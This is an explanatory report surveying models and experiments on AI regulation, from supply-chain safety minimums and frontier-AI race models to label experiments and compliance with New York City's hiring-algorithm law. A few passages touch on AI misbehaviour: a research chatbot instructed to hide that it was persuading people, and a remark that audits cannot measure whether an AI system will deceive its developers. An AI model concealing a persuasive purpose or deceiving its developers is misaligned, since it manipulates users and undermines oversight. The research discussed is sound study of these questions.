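In the last row, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than it did without a law. The companies couldn't reach this outcome through an informal agreement, because once G had invested 1, D would earn 1.25 by stopping at 1.5 but only 1 by going on to 2. G would expect D to stop early and so wouldn't invest 1. The law makes the outcome possible by removing D's option to stop early.

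A strict minimum for D alone produces the same safety in this example, so the standard for G changes only who pays. Without that standard, G does just enough to keep D in the market, and D earns nothing, so any further cost would drive D out. A minimum for G alone never backfires, but it can't raise safety above about 1.87, because G would lose money if it had to do more.

Regulating both companies isn't enough by itself. If the law required 0.1 from G and 0.8 from D, G would cut its investment to 0.1 and earn 0.79, and safety would again fall to 0.8. If the law were so strict that it required a final safety above 4, the two companies together would lose money, and nobody would make the product.

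### Whether the assumptions hold

The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products, as a hospital may well do for software that makes fewer mistakes. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many AI harms fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. A nudify app, for instance, harms the person in the picture, not the buyer. If customers pay nothing extra for safety, companies provide none without a law, so a minimum standard can't lower safety. Backfiring is therefore a risk mainly where the market already works fairly well, which is presumably not where laws are needed most.

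Treating safety as one number also implies that D can make up for whatever G leaves out. Laufer doubts this in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, observing that a medical software company can't easily find flaws inherited from the base AI model. If inspectors can detect those flaws, G has to fix them or lose the sale, so it can't cut back on safety as it does in the theoretical model. Otherwise, the product could meet the legal minimum and still be more dangerous than the theoretical model implies.

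The model assumes perfect enforcement, but the law can backfire without it. If D expects to pay an average fine of 0.01, or 1 percent of its revenue without the law, for missing the minimum of 0.8, G can invest 0.2, just enough to make compliance worthwhile for D, and earn 0.76. The assumption that the regulator can measure safety at all is a bigger one, given the problems with benchmarks.

The example also fixes how the companies share revenue. Laufer and colleagues relaxed this assumption in 49,686 simulated games, in which the companies agreed on their shares after learning of the law but before investing. Some laws still backfired under each of three bargaining rules, but only within a narrow range, and they reduced safety only modestly. Laufer and colleagues also suggest that competition between general developers could weaken the effect, since a specialist could switch to a supplier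 that had done more on safety.

The 2026 version includes some historical comparisons, such as Amazon's use of outside delivery firms. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving these firms and the financial pressure Amazon put on them, while Amazon denied liability on the grounds that the drivers worked for contractors. Amazon here resembles a G that leaves safety to D. But nobody compared Amazon's safety spending with what it would have been under other rules, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

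### A model without backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a different conclusion about a similar chain, in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money, so each firm does whatever safety work the provider hasn't done to reach the level of safety it wants. In this model, a legal minimum never lowers total safety investment, whether it applies to the firms or to the provider.

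For example, suppose firms want 10 units of safety work and the provider supplies 4, so the firms add 6. If the law requires 8 units in the finished product, nothing changes. If it requires 12, the firms add 8. If it requires 7 units from the provider, the firms cut their own work to 3, and the total stays at 10. A law for providers could therefore improve every measure of their conduct without making the finished product any safer.

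The two models differ mainly in how D responds to G's work and when the companies agree on a price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, D adds 0.5 whatever G does, so G's effort raises final safety until a legal minimum stops it from doing so. In Tsoy's model, D aims for a fixed total, so final safety doesn't depend on G's effort, and a legal minimum below that total doesn't change this. G also negotiates its fee after it has invested. If D has to do more of the safety work, it pays G less, so G bears part of the cost of cutting back.

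Which account is closer to the truth probably depends on the product. A firm that can reach its target simply by collecting more training examples resembles the firm in Tsoy's model, while a firm that has already signed a contract and finds each improvement harder than the last is more like D. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result does not guarantee that every minimum is safe.

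### When the regulator sees only paperwork

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) drops the assumption that a regulator can observe safety. In their model, an AI vendor chooses how open to be to auditors and, separately, how much to do to reduce harm. The vendor is only as open as its customers require, because more openness would cost money and help the authorities find evidence against it. It does only as much to reduce harm as the risk of a penalty justifies. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

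In a worked example with invented figures, harm occurs with a probability of 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, and eliminating it would be best for society. When customers can hardly switch to another vendor, they gain little from monitoring the product, and the probability falls only to 37 percent. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27 percent. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero, but only if the vendor can't influence them.

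In this model, stricter disclosure rules make evidence easier to find, which leads the vendor to do more about harm. But the vendor can comply fully while most of the harm continues.

### Rules for companies in a race

Some models address developers competing to build the most powerful AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies one to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the companies down, because each still gains as much from getting ahead as it would without the accord.

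Gan modelled the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, or in 69 months if a common rule limits the share of computing power each uses to make AI more capable. Gan assumed a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers that chance to 53.6 percent, whereas the common limit lowers it to 4.1 percent.

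The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the numbers as illustrations. The large benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that safety research keeps making progress in the extra months. Without that progress, slower development could mean more time with dangerous systems and no better protection.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that companies shift resources from safety to speed as the number of competitors grows. Tsoy, by contrast, found that competition generally leads companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The results are compatible because they concern different harms. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses customers to its rivals, so safety helps it compete. In a race, one company wins the prize,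 but a catastrophe hurts them all, so each company bears only part of the risk it creates.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

The supply-chain models make different predictions about outcomes that researchers could measure. The difference would be clearest under a weak rule that applies only to companies that adapt an AI model.

| Model | Effect on the original developer | Effect on the finished product |
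|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Does less safety work | Can fall to the legal minimum |
| Tsoy | No change | No change |
| Burnat and Davidson, if the rule concerns disclosure | Meets the disclosure rule exactly | Improves less than the paperwork suggests |

To check this, researchers would have to test both the base model as the developer delivers it and the finished product. If they tested only the finished product, they could miss a drop in the developer's safety work that the specialist had made up for. They would also need results from before the companies learned of the rule, to know whether the minimum was weak. Under a strict minimum, products would cluster at the legal level in both Laufer and colleagues' model and Tsoy's.

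Profits would help researchers tell those two models apart when specialists face a strict rule. In the worked case, a minimum of 2 for D alone more than doubles G's earnings. In Tsoy's model, the provider's profit falls because firms facing higher costs pay it less. A researcher with access to contracts could look for this difference in the fees without measuring safety.

Burnat and Davidson suggest testing the proxy compliance model by comparing vendors' reported results with those of independent testers, before and after the testers gain better access. If the model is right, the gap should narrow and vendors should put more work into reducing harm. They also propose comparing sectors that adopt purchasing requirements at different times, but warn that the sectors may have differed in risk from the start.

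Backfiring may be hard to find even if it exists. If a rule covers only hospitals, a developer that sells the same model to hospitals, banks and law firms has little reason to respond by cutting its safety work, since it would lose revenue from the banks and law firms. The effect should be easier to see where a developer makes a separate version for the regulated sector, or where a rule covers most of its customers.

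## Experiments on what legal requirements do

Experiments let researchers observe how companies and people respond to a requirement, which they have to assume when they build a model. Researchers can't assign a whole AI law at random, so they vary one part of it, such as the legal basis of a complaint, a label or a human reviewer. They have also studied randomised inspections and audits in older fields of regulation, such as workplace safety and pollution.

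### Takedown requests on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment with the clearest result. The researchers generated five nude images of women who don't exist, and used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that the images resembled no real person. Ten new accounts on the social network X each posted all five images. The researchers reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the posts from the other five as non-consensual nudity, which X's policy forbids. Copyright reports have legal force because a US federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly, but at the time no federal law required them to remove intimate images.

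| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | none removed |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Average views per post in three weeks | 7.4 | 9.1 |

X removed all copies of the same woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were not 25 separate decisions. Chance is still a poor explanation, because if the type of report made no difference and X was going to act against five of the ten accounts anyway, the probability of it picking exactly the five reported for copyright would be 1 in 252.

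The two kinds of report differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright form asked for a street address, a signature and a link to the original picture. In a trial run, X didn't act on a short copyright notice and asked for more information, so the researchers wrote a longer one. They also filed the copyright reports a week later than the others. These differences seem unlikely to explain a result of 25 to 0. A more serious complication is that X already had a working system for copyright notices, having handled them for years, including more than 150,000 in 2021 alone. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an established legal regime, and a new law might take time to become as effective.

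*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Li told the University of Michigan's news service that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't". That is a fair reading for X in 2024, but a platform that already removed such images quickly would have had less room to improve. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has since created a legal duty to act on nudity reports too. If legal pressure was the cause, a repeat of the experiment should find that X removes both kinds of post at similar speed.

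However, removal is a surrogate measure, and the experiment did not measure harm. The pictures showed no real person, and each post had about eight views. The researchers waited 10 to 19 days before reporting, to see whether X would find the images itself. A victim who waited that long would gain little from removal within a day of reporting, since attention to online content usually peaks within about 30 hours. In another trial run, reporting one copy of an image did not remove identical copies, even on the same account. A victim would have to find and report each copy, and start again if the picture reappeared on another site.

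The copyright route can also cause harm. X emailed the full report, including the reporter's name and address, to the account that had posted the image. A woman whose former partner posted the image might reasonably decide not to report it. X also removed 25 posts and suspended five accounts in response to requests the researchers sent under made-up identities and addresses. Someone could presumably use the same method to suppress a legitimate photograph. Li warned of such "collateral damage" from laws that require fast removal.

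### Human review of automated decisions

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether human decision-makers prevent discrimination. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

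The experiment began with 528 people in Italy and Germany, who played the part of applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay, which stood in for creditworthiness. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind left out both traits.

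The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to each make 12 choices between two applicants. They randomly assigned 460 to choose without AI, 474 to see the fair system's grades and 477 to see the generic system's. Those with the generic system learned in advance that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

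Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. Those with the fair system showed no gender bias, while those with the generic system were biased against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. In this experiment, changing the AI system did more to reduce gender bias than warning people about it.

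Human oversight probably reduced the effect of the AI's bias a good deal, because the professionals followed the AI only loosely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. If an AI system prefers the man in 80 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman, and the reviewer follows it 55 percent of the time, men get 53 of the 100 jobs (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45) instead of 80. The experiment could not measure the effect of oversight directly, because it had no group in which the AI's choice took effect automatically.

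That is much fairer to women, but a reviewer who decided by coin toss would be fairer still, with 50. The bias shrinks because the reviewer ignores much of the AI's advice, including the good advice. In the experiment, most professionals would have earned significantly more by following either system completely. A law that requires review could therefore reduce discrimination while making decisions worse.

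The professionals knew their fields, which makes the results more relevant than a test on students would be. But they saw six facts about each applicant and had no employer watching. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI. The AI Act requires organisations to give reviewers training and authority, which the experiment didn't provide. The results are also weak evidence about Colorado's new right to human review, because a Colorado reviewer will look at one rejected applicant who has complained and may have new information, whereas these professionals were making the first decision.

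### Labels on AI-generated content

Experiments have found that labelling messages as AI-generated has little effect on how persuasive they are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about public policies that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human or not labelled. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6 percent of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on attitudes, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the message.

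*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a nationally representative sample of UK adults, did find that people thought labelled text was less accurate. They were also less interested in the policy the text described, but no less likely to support that policy. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller when the experiment drew more attention to the use of generative AI. The two studies had different results for accuracy, but in both, labels hardly changed what people thought of a policy.

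*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) came closer to testing a legal duty, the AI Act's disclosure rule for chatbots. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for one side on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade.

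| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

A small study can fail to find an effect that exists, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. They set a limit of 3.7 points in either direction in advance, then tested whether the data ruled out a larger effect. After adjustment, the estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, and the 90 percent confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, was well within the limit. The label therefore probably had almost no effect on persuasion.

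The label failed because people already knew what it disclosed. In every group, 98 or 99 percent of people knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The chatbot's purpose was less obvious, and revealing it cut the shift roughly in half. People who knew the purpose also argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

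Whether the smaller shift is a benefit depends on what the chatbot told people. The researchers instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence. If its facts were right, some of the people who resisted it ended up less well informed. The warning's effect may also fade as people get used to such warnings. Participants had to send the chatbot at least two messages, whereas a voter could ignore it altogether. A real campaign could also misstate its purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

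None of these experiments is a good guide to the effects of labels on deepfake videos. Knowing whether a human or an AI wrote an argument for a tax does little to help readers judge whether the argument is sound, but viewers of a fake video of a politician taking a bribe learn from a label that the event may never have happened. Without a label, they are also much less likely to guess that the video is fake than people talking to a chatbot are to guess that it is an AI.

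Researchers can test such labels in a simulated feed, where they randomly choose which posts carry one and record what people click, like and share. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) compares this method with experiments on live platforms. In a live experiment, users behave naturally because they often don't know they are in a study, but researchers have little control over which posts the platform shows to whom. Both were true of Li and colleagues' test on X. A simulated feed gives researchers that control, but everyone assigned to see a label is shown one, whereas in practice many deepfakes are unlabeled.

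Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, measured the gap on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts on subjects such as elections and public health, and experts examined 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the deepfakes the experts found, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers also uploaded pictures and videos from ten popular AI tools, with the standard hidden markings that identify AI content, and the platforms labelled 61 percent of them.

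A label that works in a laboratory could therefore achieve little in practice. Suppose 1,000 people each see a deepfake, and 50 percent would believe it without a label but only 30 percent with one. If every deepfake had a label, 300 people would be fooled instead of 500, a fall of 40 percent. If only 33 percent had one, 434 would be fooled, a fall of 13 percent. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels also made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If that effect raised belief in the unlabelled deepfakes from 50 to 60 percent, 501 people would be fooled, about as many as with no labels.

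The law also changes incentives in ways a one-off experiment doesn't capture. Some studies find that labelled posts get fewer likes and shares, which gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, so many people who post deepfakes don't have to disclose them. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It lists labelling as one way to reduce risks but doesn't strictly require it.

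### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Several US states want chatbots to interrupt long conversations. According to the statute as quoted by PPC Land, California requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York requires a similar reminder for users of any age. The reminders are meant to stop people from becoming dependent on chatbots, and perhaps to prevent suicides.

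The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminding users they're talking to a chatbot will work. In UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide more and become more attached. It could also distress a lonely user who has nobody else to talk to. In their commentary, quoted by The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), they see "no indication" that reminders discourage attachment. The evidence that reminders do harm is also indirect. The two researchers want more care over wording and timing, according to MSUToday (2026).

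Nobody seems to have tested the legal reminder in a randomised trial. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a constant AI banner didn't make people feel less warmly towards the chatbot, which fits the criticism. But the experiment involved only a few messages about public policy, which is very different from months of conversation with an AI girlfriend.

Larger trials show that researchers can measure the relevant harms. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults, half of whom held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group reported more loneliness, lower life satisfaction and slightly more depressive feelings, and ate more meals alone. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a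 four-week trial in which 981 people were assigned to different types of conversation, by text or voice. It found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness or emotional dependence. The two results are compatible because the French trial compared chatbot use with ordinary life, while the second trial compared ways of using a chatbot.

To test reminders, researchers could give everyone the same chatbot and vary only the reminder, but they would need a very large sample. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary), each group needs about 16/*d*² people. A trial as large as the French one could detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. If a reminder had half that effect, the trial would need about 51,000 people across two groups. Participants would also have to be heavy users, because someone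 who chats for ten minutes a day would never see a reminder that appears every three hours. Even in a trial that large, suicides would probably be too rare to compare.

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, says that 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July and that there is little evidence on which design features cause emotional harm. It still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered serious harm and companies hold the data that researchers need. It also recommends reviewing the effects of any law after it passes. A chatbot company could easily assign users different wordings of a reminder at random, so a state could learn which wording works best while still giving everyone in the trial a reminder. But this trial would not show whether any reminder is better than none.

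### What managers say they would do

A law may also affect companies before anyone enforces it, because managers hear about it. In *Does Information about AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb (2022) showed more than a thousand US managers randomly chosen information about possible AI regulations, then asked them about ethical problems and their plans for AI.

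Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, and intended to adopt less AI. They planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on training their staff to use AI or buying AI software.

Using less AI could reduce harm or increase it, depending on what replaces the AI. The experiment measured managers' intentions a few minutes after they read a short text, and they could tick a box about ethics without having to act on it. They also answered before ChatGPT existed. Many companies now depend on AI, so news of a law may discourage them less. The experiment is better evidence that regulation gets managers' attention than that it changes what their companies do.

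### Random inspections and auditors

The strongest experimental evidence on real harm comes from the enforcement of older laws. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.1 to 17.7 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

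These are outcome measures taken from injury claims. The study measures how enforcement affects harm when a law is already in place. It doesn't show what the safety law as a whole achieved, because the uninspected workplaces were under the same law and knew that an inspector might come. The effect of the whole law could be much larger.

Inspections help only if they are accurate, which is a particular problem when companies pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For these factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed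 fee. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met a standard. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The regulator had changed only the auditors' incentives and kept the pollution limits the same.

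*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance rose only slightly. The economists suggest that the regulator was already using its judgment to find the worst polluters, and that the extra random visits mostly missed them. An AI regulator that knew which companies were dangerous could miss some of them by inspecting at random, so it might choose only some of its inspections by lottery.

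### The same design for AI audits

Bias audits of hiring software, such as those New York City requires, would suit the Gujarat design. A city could list the employers that use such software and choose half by lottery. Those employers would pay into a common fund, and the city would assign their auditors. The other employers would continue to choose and pay their own. A second team would repeat a sample of audits from both groups, using the original data. If the auditors chosen by employers were too lenient, their results would differ more from the repeat audits than the assigned auditors' results would.

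That comparison would test whether audits were honest, but not whether applicants got a fairer chance. To measure that, researchers could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex, and count the invitations to interview. Suppose about a quarter of applications get an invitation, and better audits would cut the gap between men's and women's invitation rates from 4 percentage points to 2. Researchers would need about 59,000 applications for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. They could run invented applicants through the software itself much more cheaply, but that would not show what human recruiters do with the scores.

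Unlike factories, which each have their own chimney, many employers share a software supplier. A fix that follows one employer's audit may therefore reach the control group too, just as SB 53 may benefit people in Texas. The city could avoid this by assigning whole suppliers, with all their customers, to one group or the other, but this would greatly reduce statistical power. If 20 suppliers had 20 employers each, and half of the variation in discrimination came from differences between suppliers, the 400 employers would provide only as much information as 400/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 38, independent ones.

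The problem is worse for frontier developers because there are only a few of them. A regulator could still randomise within a company, for example by announcing audits of the incident records for some products and auditing the others without warning. If incidents were missing more often from the records audited without warning, the prospect of an audit must have improved reporting. But staff might keep better records for every product once they knew audits were possible, which would hide part of the effect.

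The second team in Gujarat could check the first reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. Auditors can similarly recheck a hiring tool's selection rates, but they have no comparable way to measure the chance that an AI system will deceive its developers or help someone build a weapon. A trial of better-paid, independent auditors could show whether they find more faults in such systems, but not whether fixing those faults makes a disaster less likely.

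## Compliance with New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City doesn't know which employers use the hiring software that Local Law 144 covers, whereas the regulator in Gujarat at least knew which factories it had to check. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an auditor, and they choose and pay their own. Researchers have studied compliance in some detail since the law took effect in July 2023, but they haven't measured discrimination.

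### What the law requires

Employers and employment agencies must repeat the bias audit every year with an independent auditor, post a summary on their website and tell candidates that they use an automated tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. *Null Compliance* points out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

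The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects (the selection rate) for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

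Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be due to chance. A tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six.

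Local Law 144 sets no limit on the ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under federal discrimination law.

The law's drafters relied on publicity instead of a limit on bias. They expected job seekers to see the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, and the risk of lawsuits to push employers and software suppliers towards fairer ones. But applicants can avoid those employers only if they find the audit, understand it and have another job to apply for. The law doesn't require employers to offer a human alternative to the tool, though other laws may, for example for applicants with disabilities. An applicant who dislikes an audit's results may therefore have to give up on the job.

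### What a missing audit means

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* reports that the students and researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13; 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

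The students could not see notices that employers send only to people who apply. Most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. But the students probably searched more thoroughly than a real applicant would, and they still found it frustrating. Many documents that looked like audits turned out to be privacy policies, diversity statements or reports on pay.

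*Null Compliance* argues that nobody can know whether 95 percent of the employers broke the law, because of how the city defined a covered tool. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's.

Suppose two employers use the same program. One gives the program's score 50 percent of the weight, the interview 30 percent and the CV 20 percent, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 45 percent and the interview 55 percent, so it doesn't. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which one needs an audit, and the first could escape the law by changing its weights slightly or by falsely claiming that it had.

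The paper calls this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The employer may use no software, or may give it too little weight for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it decided to hide. The 18 audits would be a compliance rate of 60 percent if 30 of the 391 employers had covered tools, but only 6 percent if 300 did.

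The researchers wrote to the employers, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York City. This is one of the few documented cases of the law affecting how a company hires. Whether applicants gained depends on how fairly the company's recruiters treat them without the software.

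### Why the published results look good

The 18 audits included only 13 different reports, because some employers posted the same report as their supplier. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate that rule.

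Selective publication could explain the difference. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a ratio below 0.8 posted on a company's website, and losing a discrimination case can cost the company far more than the city's fines. *Null Compliance* also mentions an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

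Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 of them get good results. If 20 of those 60 publish but only 1 of the other 40 does, then 20 of the 21 published audits (95 percent) will look good, even though 40 percent of the tools failed. Published ratios could also improve from year to year just because more employers learned to hide bad ones.

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results needed to tell whether a tool had become fairer. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

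Even the ratios in a published audit may be far from the true ones, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The table shows how much the ratio depends on their sex.

| The 50 applicants of unrecorded sex | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
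|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 150 | 0.67 |
| All men | 60 of 150 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 men who advanced, 40 women who didn't | 60 of 110 | 40 of 140 | 0.52 |

The last row is an extreme case, and real applicants who skip the question are unlikely to divide so neatly. But when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that the audited tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

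They also criticise the measure itself. For a tool that scores applicants instead of selecting them, the audit reports what share of each group scored above the median. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, and the audit would not show this disparity.

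Averaging across jobs can hide bias too. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for nursing jobs. Overall, it advances 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is 1, even though it is 0.67 for each job. The city lets employers use audits that pool data from several employers with the same supplier, which makes such cancellation more likely.

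Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, showed that this happens in practice. They obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap too large to be explained by chance. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

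The data come from many countries and cover December 2018 to December 2022, before the law took effect. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race. The result is still a serious problem for Local Law 144, because the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between a pooled ratio and a ratio for one position. An employer could follow the guidance in good faith and publish a favorable ratio for a tool that is biased in some positions.

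### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and for the first two years it mostly waited for complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, who ran the agency at the time, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to enforce the law, and had an "education-first" policy.

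The State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency that enforces the law received two complaints about hiring tools in that time. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. But even if the helpline lost the same share of real complaints, people would have made only about eight. The number is probably low mainly because rejected applicants don't know what the software did, or that the law exists.

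The agency had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly.

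All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. These employers were the most likely to be trying to comply, so the 17 problems don't show how common violations are among other employers. The agency accurately told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this was not reassuring given how it had looked for violations.

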